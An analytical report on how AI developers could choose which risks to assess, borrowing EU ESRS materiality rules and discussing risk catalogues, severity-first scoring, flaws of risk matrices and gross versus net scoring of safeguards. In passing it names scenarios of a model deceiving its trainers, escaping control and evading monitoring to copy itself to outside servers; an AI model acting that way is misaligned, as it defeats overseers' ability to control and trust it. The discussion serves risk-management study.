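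The rule can also be read more generously. "Impacts" in the ESRS include potential ones, so an area can contain a material impact even if the harm is improbable. On this reading, the company asks whether a search is likely to find something material, rather than whether the disaster is likely to happen. A developer that borrowed the rule should adopt this reading explicitly. It could also use the top-down shortcut only to put topics forward, never to rule them out. This would mean some extra short reviews of topics that turn out not to matter, which seems like little work compared with a full assessment.

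A developer can't draw up a full list of candidate risks from past incidents alone, because some kinds of accident haven't happened yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also points out that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. They may therefore contain the events that attracted the most publicity, rather than the most probable or severe ones.

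Older safety-critical industries have methods for thinking of such accidents. In a structured "what if" exercise, a group works through prompt words such as "timing" or "amount". For a coding agent, "timing" might prompt someone to ask what happens if the agent keeps working after its user has gone home. Another method, the fishbone diagram, starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes, so nobody needs to have seen the outcome before. According to Ziosi and colleagues, earlier researchers recommended it for highly uncertain AI risks but warned that it handles non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers, poorly. These methods take more staff time than looking at the business model, and their results depend on who takes part, but they give participants a reason to think about something unfamiliar.

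### Starting from a catalogue

A developer can rely less on its own imagination by starting from an existing list. The EU Code of Practice contains a very short one, the four risks that every signatory must assess. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a free public database, is much longer.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository* by searching academic databases and asking experts for documents that classify the risks of AI. By December 2025 they had included 74 documents, extracted 1,725 risks from them and sorted most of these risks into 24 types. The types include fraud, environmental harm, the concentration of power, the welfare of AI systems and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The researchers suggest that organisations use the 24 types as a checklist before they deploy a system.

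The case for a checklist is that experts who draw up their own lists leave out many risks. The 74 documents covered 8 of the 24 risk types on average, and the most thorough covered 20. The Code's four required risks would fall under three or four types, since weapons and cyber attacks share one.

A checklist might have helped with sycophancy too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* includes emotional dependence on AI systems in its definition of "overreliance and unsafe use". If OpenAI had gone through the 24 types of risk and recorded an answer for each, it might still not have tested for this one before launch, but it would have had to decide not to and write down why.

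The catalogue still depends on existing knowledge, because its compilers can include only what somebody has already published. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the catalogue grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 sixteen months later. In the last year of that period, the number of risk types rose only from the 23 in the Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) to 24. This is probably partly because the types already cover nearly everything, and partly because they are so broad that almost any new risk fits one of them.

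These types are too broad to use directly as candidate risks, with about 63 entries each on average. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers everything from malware to nuclear weapons, which no single test could assess. Other types, such as "governance failure", describe conditions in the world that a developer cannot test for in a model. A developer would have to break each type down into specific ways its own model could contribute to harm and use those as its candidate risks.

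The entries also reflect what researchers have paid attention to. Only 7% of the source documents discussed risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 13% of the coded risks arise before deployment. That neglected 13% would include a model escaping control during training or internal use. The catalogue also has no information on how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk might make another worse. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. A developer that had considered all 24 categories might well think it had finished, so it should treat the catalogue as a minimum and hold the "what if" exercise as well.

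A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), adds the missing judgements of likelihood and severity. It surveyed 272 experts, who rated the 24 types over three rounds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative summarises the results in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms.

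The 18 risks are plainly not independent, since an AI-assisted pandemic could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and weapons. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but with the overlap the true figure would be lower. The threshold also combines unequal harms, because $100 billion in damage is a far smaller disaster than a million deaths. Even so, a developer that wanted to drop one of these types at the outset as too unlikely would have to explain why it disagreed with the panel. The survey is much less useful for shortening the list, since three quarters of the types reach the 10% mark.

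The developer needs to record how each risk got onto the list. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a risk register that includes the assumptions behind the search, the methods used and each change over time. A developer that uses the MIT catalogue should also note which version it used and identify the types by name rather than number, because the website and the paper number two of them differently.

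### How far to look into what customers build

Most people who use an AI model do so through a product, often one that the model's developer did not make. A software company might build a medical assistant on the model and sell it to a hospital, where a doctor relies on it to treat a patient. If the assistant recommends the wrong dose, is that one of the model developer's impacts?

Under the ESRS, a developer's impacts can include harms connected with it through its products and indirect business relationships. EFRAG gives an example from the supply side. If a company's products contain cobalt that children mined, the harm is connected with the company through its supplier, the smelter, the minerals trader and the mine. The rule sets no maximum number of steps, so by the same logic a developer is connected with harm to a patient further down the chain.

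Several other provisions limit how much detail a company must gather about the more distant parts of its value chain. It need not collect information on every business in the chain. It may use estimates, sector averages and other general data instead of asking each business directly, and the rules cap what it may demand from smaller ones. For its first three years of reporting, a company that lacks necessary information about its value chain must explain how it tried to get it, why it failed and what it plans to do next.

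An AI developer could not study every application built on its model, but it could examine the main kinds, such as medical advice, companionship, hiring and autonomous coding, and ask what could go wrong in each. It could then put the worst possibilities on its list of candidate risks.

The ESRS do not specify who should carry out the full assessment. Deciding this is unusually hard for AI because the same company may develop a model, sell it and build products on it, while its customers may retrain the model for their own purposes. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list who depends on whom and who is responsible for what, so risks can go unnoticed where one company's system connects to another's.

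*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sensibly proposes that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. In the hospital example, the developer is best placed to find out how often the model invents medical facts and whether its safeguards survive retraining, while the hospital knows how rushed its doctors are and whether anybody checks the dose. Under this principle, the developer cannot leave testing for a dangerous capability to its customers on the ground that they control the final product, since few of them could do it.

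Barrett and colleagues also want developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. OpenAI includes a risk in its tracked list only if it is measurable. A candidate list doesn't need this condition, because listing a risk commits the developer only to considering it.

Misuse is hardest to track when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer has no contract with most users and cannot see what they do with the model. The impact test would still apply, since any harm is connected with the developer's product. But the developer cannot use usage records to find risks it missed, and it cannot recall the copies, so it has more reason to search widely for risks before release.

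## Scoring harm to people: severity, likelihood and the cut-off

After listing candidate risks, a developer has to decide which are serious enough to assess in full. Under the ESRS impact test, it would judge how severe and how likely each harm is. These criteria are sensible, but a common way of combining them into a score can rank a rare catastrophe below a routine problem.

### The impact test

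EFRAG's general standard counts only severity for harms that have already happened, but both severity and likelihood for potential ones. If a potential harm affects human rights, however, its severity "takes precedence over its likelihood".

Severity has three characteristics. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how widespread it is, and irremediable character is how far anyone can restore the victims or the environment to their earlier state. Any one of them can make a harm severe. If a chatbot talked one user into suicide, the scope would be as small as possible, but the harm would be grave and final. If a breach exposed the email addresses of 200 million users, each of them would suffer very little, but the scope would be enormous. Both could count as severe:

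*severe = grave ∪ widespread ∪ irremediable*

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. For harm to people, the severity criterion alone requires the harm to be both grave and widespread, with thousands dead or gravely injured. Neither the suicide nor the leaked addresses would come close to meeting that criterion.

Under the ESRS, any characteristic can make a harm severe, but it does not necessarily do so. Suppose a faulty update wasted one minute for each of 500 million users. The loss would be widespread and permanent, adding up to about 950 years, but few people would call it severe. A developer therefore still has to decide how grave, widespread or permanent a harm must be to count as severe.

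It also has to avoid losing the "any one" rule in the arithmetic. Suppose the leaked addresses score 1 out of 5 for scale, 5 for scope and 2 for irremediable character. The average is about 2.7. The software company VERSO sells a tool for materiality assessments, and VERSO's *How is the materiality assessment carried out?* gives a default cut-off of 3 out of 5 for impact materiality, which customers can change. A developer that averaged the three scores and used that cut-off would drop the leak, even though its scope score is as high as possible. Taking the highest score instead keeps it:

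*severity = max(scale, scope, irremediable character)*

Using the maximum score follows the standard but does not help rank risks, because a single suicide and a pandemic that kills ten million people both score 5. A developer could use the maximum to decide which risks to assess, but would need something else to decide which to assess first.

Numerical scores are optional under the 2026 text. If a harm is plainly severe, as a pandemic would be, a company may also skip assessing the separate characteristics of severity, such as how irremediable the harm is.

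### Where "severity first" comes from

The rule that severity takes precedence over likelihood comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. Under the commentary on Principle 14, companies judge an impact's severity by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", the same three terms that the ESRS now use.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot tackle every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. The principle doesn't mention likelihood.

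The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, explains the omission. Ordinary risk management treats probability and severity as primary factors, but for human rights severity must dominate, and a low probability "alone cannot justify reducing the priority" of a severe harm. Under the guide, compensation makes a harm remediable, and therefore less severe, only so far as it restores the victims to their earlier position, so a developer could not make deaths count as less severe by buying insurance.

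Under the original rule, a company addresses its worst harms first but must still address the others later. The ESRS use the rule for a different purpose, as part of a test for what is material. An AI developer with thirty candidate risks and enough staff for ten assessments is arguably closer to the situation Ruggie had in mind than a company writing a sustainability report is.

The rule would cover most of the catastrophes on developers' lists. The United Nations guide gives harm to people's life and health as an example of an impact whose severity may be self-evident, and a biological attack would certainly cause such harm. A cyber attack that only destroyed property might not count as a human rights harm, and the developer would then combine severity with likelihood as usual.

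But neither the ESRS nor the guide provides a formula for "precedence". On a strict reading, a company ranks all its potential harms by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties. On a looser reading, a sufficiently severe harm goes on the list whatever its likelihood, and the combined score determines which other harms do.

### A worked example

Consider a developer with two candidate risks. All the numbers here are invented.

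| | AI-aided biological attack | Routine wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Likelihood score (1 to 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Severity × likelihood | 5 | 10 |
| Chance in a given year | 0.1% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 20 |

If the developer multiplies the scores and sets its cut-off at 8, it will assess the risk of wrong advice but not the risk of the attack, even though the attack has fifty times as many expected deaths. The attack's score is half that of the wrong advice, so the scores understate its relative risk by a factor of 100.

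There are other ways to compare the two besides expected deaths. Someone who thinks that losing a million people at once is worse than losing them separately would put the attack even further ahead. Someone who distrusts small probabilities would give the attack less weight, because it kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000, but they would have to discount it heavily to close a fiftyfold gap.

Lowering the cut-off to 5 would include the attack, but it would be a crude fix. Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, 13 reach a cut-off of 8 and 17 reach a cut-off of 5. The four added pairs include the one that describes the attack and one that describes a certain but trivial harm, which also scores 5. The attack would still rank below the wrong advice. Other risks are affected too, because any harm with a likelihood score of 1 scores at most 5 overall. A cut-off above 5 therefore excludes all such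 harms, including human extinction.

A severity-first rule on the looser reading would be:

*assess if severity = 5, or if severity × likelihood ≥ 8*

The attack now goes on the list because of its severity, and the wrong advice because of its combined score. The strict reading ranks the attack first and the wrong advice second, which also seems right. But if the chance of the attack were one in ten billion, its expected toll would be 0.0001 deaths a year, and the strict reading would still rank it above a problem that kills 20 people every year. The looser reading is therefore better for drawing up the list, and the developer should order the list using its best estimates of the real quantities.

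The example is unfair to the ESRS in one way, because the severity score of 2 is a single grade for the size of the event. Under the "any one" rule, a fatal harm could be severe however few people it killed. If people were already dying from the wrong advice, it would also be an actual harm, and likelihood would not count. There is a strong case for listing the wrong advice under either method, but multiplying severity by likelihood leaves the attack off the list.

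### Why five-point scales go wrong

A risk matrix is a table that combines a severity score with a likelihood score. Critics have attacked risk matrices for years, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with them. The most basic is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they only give an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score has no defined meaning.

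The numbers chosen for the severity levels can change how risks rank. Suppose the developer relabels its five severity levels 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 and leaves the likelihood scores alone. The harms stay in the same order of severity, but the attack now scores 81 × 1 = 81 and the wrong advice 3 × 5 = 15. Their ranking has reversed even though the developer has learned nothing new about either risk.

The original labels fail here because a step in severity is much larger than a step in likelihood. Deaths rise from 20 at severity 2 to 1,000,000 at severity 5, which is a factor of about 37 per step on average. The yearly chance rises from 0.1% at likelihood 1 to 100% at likelihood 5, a factor of about 5.6 per step. One step up in severity is therefore worth about two steps up in likelihood, but the labels run from 1 to 5 on both scales, as if the steps were equal.

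*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, which found that labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 improved understanding when the underlying scales were not linear. But these labels can still give the wrong answer. If the developer used them on both scales, the attack would score 625 × 1 = 625 and the wrong advice would score 5 × 625 = 3,125. To give the right answer, the labels have to match the real sizes of the steps, and a developer that already knows those sizes has little need for the labels.

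Scores also hide differences within a level, which critics call range compression. Sutherland and colleagues took their likelihood bands from the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of threats to the country. The lowest band contains everything with a chance below 0.2%, so it would include both a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills a million people, even though the expected deaths are 1,000 in the first case and one in the second. The same problem occurs at the top of a severity scale, where the last level covers everything from a very bad accident to the end of humanity.

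*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst hazards tend to be the rarest, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

Negative correlation between frequency and severity causes trouble because it produces more pairs in which one hazard is more frequent and the other more severe. Ranking such a pair requires deciding how much frequency is worth how much severity, and in a matrix that trade-off depends on how the categories happen to be labelled. Almost any method will correctly rank a pair in which one hazard is both more frequent and more severe. An AI developer's candidate risks probably include many of the harder pairs, since bad answers are common and mostly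 mild, while pandemics are rare and terrible.

Some of the errors underrate small harms. Krisper repeats an example in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak would be rated negligible in severity and so a medium risk overall, while the large one would be a high risk. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. A developer that gave severity more weight in every case could make the same mistake with a chatbot that does a little damage in each of a hundred million conversations.

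Severity-first rules also have a weakness, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. A review of risk matrices in the oil industry, in JPT, lists this tendency, called centring bias, among the matrices' known faults. If a cautious committee gave the biological attack a severity of 4 because 5 felt melodramatic, the severity-first rule would not apply, and the combined score would be 4. Krisper mentions a simple way to counter this, which is to add a level more extreme than the one people should be using.

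### A materiality score made for AI

At least one published materiality formula is specifically about AI. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed it with the investment manager Alphinity to help investors judge how companies use AI. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ESG and AI*, describe the method (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). An investor gives each use of AI three scores:

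- *R*, for regulatory risk, based on categories adapted from the EU AI Act;
- *I*, for impact, which is high if the use affects at least eight of nine environmental and social topics, medium for four to seven, and low for three or fewer;
- *S*, for reach, which depends on whether the risks concern one industry or the whole economic system.

The materiality score is a weighted sum:

*F = w₁R + w₂I + w₃S*

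Lee and colleagues set all three weights to 1. A score of 2 or more means high materiality, a score from 1 to just under 2 means medium, and a score below 1 means low. Investors can change these cut-offs and overrule the result.

The formula has no term for likelihood, so the biological attack would not score lower for being rare. This avoids the error in the worked example but leaves out half of the ESRS test for potential harms. Two uses of AI with the same effects get the same score even if one is a thousand times more likely to cause them.

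The impact score has a more serious fault, because it depends on how many topics a use affects, not how badly it affects them. In Lee and colleagues' example, credit scoring affects six topics, from carbon emissions to human rights, so its impact is medium. A model that helped somebody release a pathogen might affect only three (health and safety, human rights, and customers and the community), so its impact would be low even if a million people died. This is an extreme form of range compression, because the number of victims has no effect on the score.

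Good effects also raise the score as much as bad ones do. That suits an investor looking for both opportunities and threats, but a benefit such as better recycling shouldn't add to the list of risks a developer must assess.

Depending on the weights, the regulatory and reach scores might still lift the pathogen risk over the cut-off, but adding ordinal scores has no more mathematical basis than multiplying them. Lee and colleagues designed the formula as a first screen for fairly ordinary uses such as insurance pricing and fraud detection, and they follow it with ten governance indicators and 42 detailed questions. A developer could adapt the formula by replacing the count of topics with the severity of the worst effect on any one topic, which would bring it close to the ESRS rule.

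### Likelihoods that nobody can estimate well

Krisper proposes replacing risk matrices with estimates of real quantities, given as ranges to show the uncertainty. This is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because nobody knows the probabilities.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why the likelihood of harm from AI is hard to estimate, including a lack of historical data. Engineers train AI models instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour, and a model may behave differently in use than in testing. The steps leading to a disaster also depend on one another in ways that are hard to model. Developers mostly measure capabilities, which are only one input to risk. A test can show that a model can give instructions for making a pathogen, but not how many people would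 try to make one or how many of them have a laboratory.

Structured expert judgement is a partial answer. A developer can train experts to calibrate their estimates, question them under a formal protocol and combine the results. It can also run thousands of simulations that draw on the whole range of estimates instead of a single figure.

Keeping the range of estimates matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. Suppose three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of the attack at one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The middle estimate gives 1,000 expected deaths, while the average, about 0.37%, gives about 3,670. The highest estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, and the lowest hardly affects it. So if the experts disagree widely, the developer should usually give the risk more weight than it would get from the middle estimate. A cautious analyst who gives a poorly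 understood risk a low score for lack of evidence does the opposite.

Some engineers add a third score for how hard a failure is to detect. Touzet and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to deceive the people who train it. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The overall score is extreme, which they think justifies significant investment in studying the risk further. Krisper criticizes this kind of score and questions whether a hazard is really less severe just because we can detect it. That criticism is fair for a score meant to measure danger, but detectability seems relevant to choosing what to assess, because a special test is most useful for a problem that nobody would otherwise notice.

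A developer can also make its process checkable when outsiders can't check the probability. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends that organisations document that they followed a specific practice, even where they cannot yet measure the probability or the consequences. An outsider could then at least see that the developer considered the attack and what assumptions it made.

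Older industries also manage risk without perfect probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. A severity-first rule is similar in structure, applying a fixed rule to the most severe harms and a combined score to the rest. The comparison is loose, because guaranteeing that a reactor will shut down is very different from promising to study a risk, which also takes far fewer resources.

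### Keeping out imaginary catastrophes

If severity alone can put a risk on the list, it is hard to keep any risk off it. Someone could imagine a way for a translation model to cause human extinction. However implausible the scenario, extinction is as severe as a harm can be, so a strict reading would put it at the top. A developer could spend its whole budget on such scenarios while real users came to harm. Even a list of only plausible risks would be long, as suggested by the expert survey in which 18 of 24 risk types had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10% by 2030.

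The UN principles help only a little. They let a company deal with harms in order, so it doesn't have to deal with everything on a long list at once. But the problem remains if far-fetched catastrophes come first.

A better reply is to require a minimum level of plausibility. The 2026 text comes closest with the phrase "deemed likely to arise", but a careless reader could use it to exclude the unlikely disasters that putting severity first is meant to catch. OpenAI's criterion, which requires an identifiable causal path but no minimum probability, is more useful.

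A numerical floor is possible too, and the worked example suggests where to put it. The developer already thinks that 20 expected deaths a year are worth assessing. An attack that would kill a million people reaches the same expected toll at a yearly chance of

*20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 50,000*

The developer now only has to decide whether the attack is more or less likely than that, which is easier than estimating its probability. Suppose the attack needs four things to go wrong in a given year, each with a 10% chance given the ones before it. The combined chance is one in 10,000, so the attack goes on the list. If it needed a fifth such step, the chance would fall to one in 100,000 and the attack would stay off the list.

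The result depends heavily on the estimate for each step. If two of the five steps had a 20% chance instead of 10%, the total would be one in 25,000 and the attack would be back on the list. The method also fails for the very largest harms. For the death of eight billion people, the floor would be one in 400 million a year, which no panel of experts can distinguish from zero.

For extinction and similar harms, then, the floor has to be based on evidence. The developer could write out each step on the path to the harm and check whether an experiment, an incident, a test result or a well-understood mechanism supports it. The translation model scenario falls below the floor because nobody can describe the middle steps between the model and the harm. The scenario in which a model evades monitoring and copies itself to outside servers does much better because researchers can test for most of the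 steps.

The result then depends heavily on how the developer treats a step with no evidence either way. If it excludes the risk, it brings back the loop in which nobody studies a risk because nobody has studied it. If it includes every risk that nobody has disproved, it brings back the problem of the translation model. The sensible compromise is to give such a risk a short review, perhaps a few days of a specialist's time, focused on the weakest step. The developer would drop the risk if the review found a good reason why that step would fail, and otherwise keep it for a fuller assessment.

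It would also have to define "severe", since so much now depends on the word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths is an exception, and it gives readers something concrete to dispute.

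### Should the cut-off for assessing be lower?

The ESRS leave the cut-off to the company. EFRAG's *IG1* (2023), the guidance on materiality assessment under the 2023 text, tells companies to set "appropriate quantitative and/or qualitative thresholds for reporting purposes". A developer could reuse its reporting cut-off, but there is a good case for a lower one, at least for some risks.

The case for a low cut-off is that a needless assessment takes some specialists' time, while a developer that fails to assess a serious risk may release the model without safeguards that an assessment would have shown it needed. Doctors likewise accept many false alarms from a cheap screening test, because a missed cancer keeps growing while a false alarm can be corrected by a second test.

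Specialists are scarce, so each risk that a lower cut-off adds to the list takes time from the others, and a developer that assessed sixty risks badly might be less safe than one that assessed ten well. This is a strong argument against lowering the full-assessment cut-off for all risks, but a much weaker one against using a low cut-off for a short review and then a higher one for the full assessment. Google already has two levels of capability threshold with different duties attached, so there is precedent for more than one cut-off.

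The developer should also ask how much an assessment could change. In the worked example, suppose that a full assessment of the biological attack would lead to safeguards that cut the risk by only 1%. That would save 10 expected lives a year. Testing the wrong advice might be far more effective and prevent half of the deaths, which would also save 10. A rough rule would be:

*value of assessing = chance of harm × size of harm × share that the assessment could prevent*

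Under this rule, a huge risk can be worth assessing even if the assessment is unlikely to achieve much. A smaller harm can also be worth assessing if testing would lead to an easy fix, so catastrophes don't automatically take priority.

It also means that the cut-off for assessing a harm should sometimes be higher than the cut-off for reporting it. Suppose a developer has measured its model's wrong advice for years, knows roughly how many people it hurts and is already working on it. The harm belongs in a public report, but another full assessment might tell the developer almost nothing, and routine monitoring would be enough. With a poorly understood risk of mass death, the developer may have little to report yet but a great deal to find out. The cut-off for assessing should therefore be lower for harms that are both severe and poorly understood, and need not be lowered for the rest.

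The developer should choose its cut-off before it scores any risks, because if it already knew the scores, it could pick the cut-off that gave it the list it wanted. In the worked example, choosing 5 or 8 as the cut-off determines whether anyone studies a risk with a thousand expected deaths a year, and both choices are consistent with the ESRS.

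## Whether safeguards count before a risk is scored

In the worked example, the yearly chance of an AI-aided biological attack was 0.1%, with no indication of whether that was before or after the developer's safeguards. Gross scoring means scoring a risk as if the developer had no safeguards, and net scoring means counting them first.

Suppose 0.1% is the gross figure and the developer believes its safeguards stop 99% of attacks (these numbers are invented too). The gross score is then 1,000 expected deaths a year and the net score is 10. If the cut-off is 20, as before, the attack goes on the assessment list only under gross scoring. The net score falls below the cut-off once the safeguards stop more than 98% of attacks. Net scoring therefore requires the developer to know whether its safeguards stop 97% or 99% of attacks before it does the assessment that would tell it.

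### The rule in the 2026 text

Paragraph 43 of EFRAG's general standard treats actual and potential harms differently. A company scores an actual harm as it occurred during the reporting year, so measures that limited the harm lower its score, but repairs made during the year do not. In EFRAG's example of an oil spill, containing the oil is mitigation and repairing the damage is remediation.

In the sycophancy case, OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update would probably count as containment, because it shortened users' exposure. If OpenAI had also paid for counselling for people the update had hurt, that would have counted as repair and would not have lowered the harm's score that year.

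For a potential harm, safeguards count only if the company has already implemented them and can reasonably assume that they reduce the harm's severity or likelihood. Plans don't count, nor do policies that need future action to be effective. AI developers would find this condition hard to meet, because their safety frameworks consist largely of promises about what they will do once a model reaches some threshold. OpenAI's commitment to put strong safeguards on any model that reaches its High threshold would not lower a risk's score until those safeguards were running.

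The last part of the rule concerns risks that a company manages well. When the company assesses an impact, it has to consider that readers may need information about it however well it is managed. EFRAG's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) gives the example of health and safety in high-impact sectors, where a company can never eliminate the harm completely. A mining company with an excellent safety record would probably still have to report on accidents.

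### How EFRAG arrived at the rule

The 2023 text had no rule on any of this. By March 2024, commenters on EFRAG's *Draft IG 1* (2024), the draft guidance on materiality assessment, were asking EFRAG to clarify gross and net scoring of environmental harms. When the first companies reported, some scored harms before prevention and others after, which made their reports harder to compare.

EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025) includes a first attempt at a rule, from July 2025. A company would count its safeguards if it had supportable evidence that they worked. But if it needed significant ongoing action to keep a potential harm below the materiality level, it would have to score the harm without that action. An appendix gave detailed guidance for different situations. EFRAG later removed the appendix as too complex and also dropped the exception for ongoing action.

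EFRAG was trying to avoid both under-reporting and over-reporting. Under pure net scoring, companies could leave out a serious danger as soon as somebody managed it, while pure gross scoring would have them report even harms they had successfully prevented. EFRAG also kept the words "gross" and "net" out of the rule because it thought their existing meanings in business risk management would confuse people.

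Some members of EFRAG's board preferred gross scoring as the general principle. They worried that companies would otherwise have to do extra paperwork to prove that their safeguards worked. The board kept net scoring for potential harms but relaxed the standard of proof. It added the words "reasonably assumed" to spare companies that paperwork, according to EFRAG's *Log of Amendments by Standard* (2025).

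EFRAG's technical expert group had also recommended that, for some topics, companies should score severity and likelihood without considering safeguards. The board extended this provision to more topics but softened it. Companies now only have to "take this into account", so the final rule does not require them to leave safeguards out of the score for any topic.

EFRAG (2025) records that when the expert group voted on 24 November, two members described the treatment of gross and net as "still complex and unclear". One of them voted against the general standard, partly for this reason. A board member and a member of the expert group objected that the provision on well-managed risks was circular. The provision reverses the usual two stages, since an impact can become material because readers want information about it.

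That objection matters less for an assessment list, because the developer can judge a risk by its own release decision instead of by the reader's needs. If it would not release the model without working safeguards against a risk, that risk belongs on the list, however good the safeguards look.

### Assuming what the assessment should test

Net scoring is circular in a different way for AI developers, who have to know how well a safeguard works before they decide whether to do the assessment that would tell them. A factory owner can reasonably assume that sprinklers reduce fire damage, because sprinklers have been putting out fires for well over a century. A filter on a new AI model has no such record, so specialists have to spend days or weeks trying to get past it to find out how well it works. That testing is a large part of a full assessment. A developer that wrongly assumes the filter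 works can score the risk below the cut-off and skip the assessment that would have revealed the mistake.

EFRAG notes that ineffective safeguards don't reduce severity or likelihood, so they shouldn't lower a risk's score. But this doesn't help a company that mistakenly believes its safeguard works.

A more careful developer could use net scoring but allow for the chance that its safeguards fail. Suppose it is 90% sure that they stop 99% of attacks and thinks there is a 10% chance that they stop none. The expected toll is then

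*0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 deaths a year*

This is more than five times the cut-off, so the attack goes back on the list. To leave it off, the developer would have to be about 99% sure that the safeguards work. That is much more confidence than "reasonably assumed" suggests, and it would be hard to justify without the tests that a full assessment would include.

The exception that EFRAG dropped would have suited AI better than the rule it adopted. Filters and monitoring are ongoing actions because the developer has to keep responding as attackers find new ways around them. Under the July 2025 draft, a developer that relied on them to reduce a severe risk would have had to score the risk as if they were not in place.

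### One model, two assessment lists

Anthropic's two most capable products show how much can depend on this choice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

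Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with version 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage.

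If Anthropic chose which risks to assess by scoring them net of safeguards, cyber attacks might be on the list for Mythos but not for Fable. That would be odd, because both have the same underlying ability to break into computers. It would also be risky, because anyone who got past Fable's filters or stole the model would have that ability without the safeguards.

Net scoring could take cyber attacks off the list of risks to assess for both Fable and Mythos. Fable's score falls because of its filters, and Mythos's score falls because Anthropic vets its users. Suppose the cut-off is a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each product scores 0.06%. Both fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one leads to an attack is about 0.12% if the two are independent. A developer that used net scoring would at least have to add up the risk across every version of a model.

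The net score would also change whenever the developer adjusted the filters. In June Anthropic said that it had tuned them conservatively and was working to reduce how often they caught harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A net score depends on how many dangerous requests get past the filters, which that figure doesn't measure.

None of this means that Anthropic uses net scoring to decide what to test. It published a single system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for both 5.2 products. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card covers biological threats and cyber each in its own part, separate from the chapter on safeguards.

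### The case for net scoring

Net scoring has two advantages. It measures the risk that the public faces after safeguards, whereas a gross score describes a situation that may never exist. It also rewards developers for prevention, because a good safeguard lowers the net score but not the gross score.

Gross scoring also produces a longer list of risks to assess. Almost any capable model would look dangerous without filters, monitoring or security, so specialists could spend months on dangers that the company dealt with years ago. Some safeguards are too simple to be worth testing. If a model can't produce audio, for example, the developer doesn't need experts to confirm that it won't imitate anyone's voice.

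These are good reasons to use the net score, but mostly when deciding whether to release a model. At that point the developer needs to know how much danger people will face, and it should get credit for safeguards that work. When it is choosing which risks to assess, it usually doesn't yet know whether its safeguards work. The brakes comparison fails for the same reason. Drivers can trust their brakes because engineers tested them, and those engineers started by asking what would happen if the brakes failed.

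### Gross for the list, net for the release

A developer could therefore put a risk on its assessment list if the gross score reaches the cut-off, test both the danger and the safeguards, and then use the net score to decide whether to release the model. In the example, the biological attack goes on the list with 1,000 expected deaths a year. If testing shows that the safeguards stop 97% of attacks rather than the 99% the developer had assumed, the net toll is 30 deaths a year instead of 10. The developer can then improve the safeguards or decide not to release the model.

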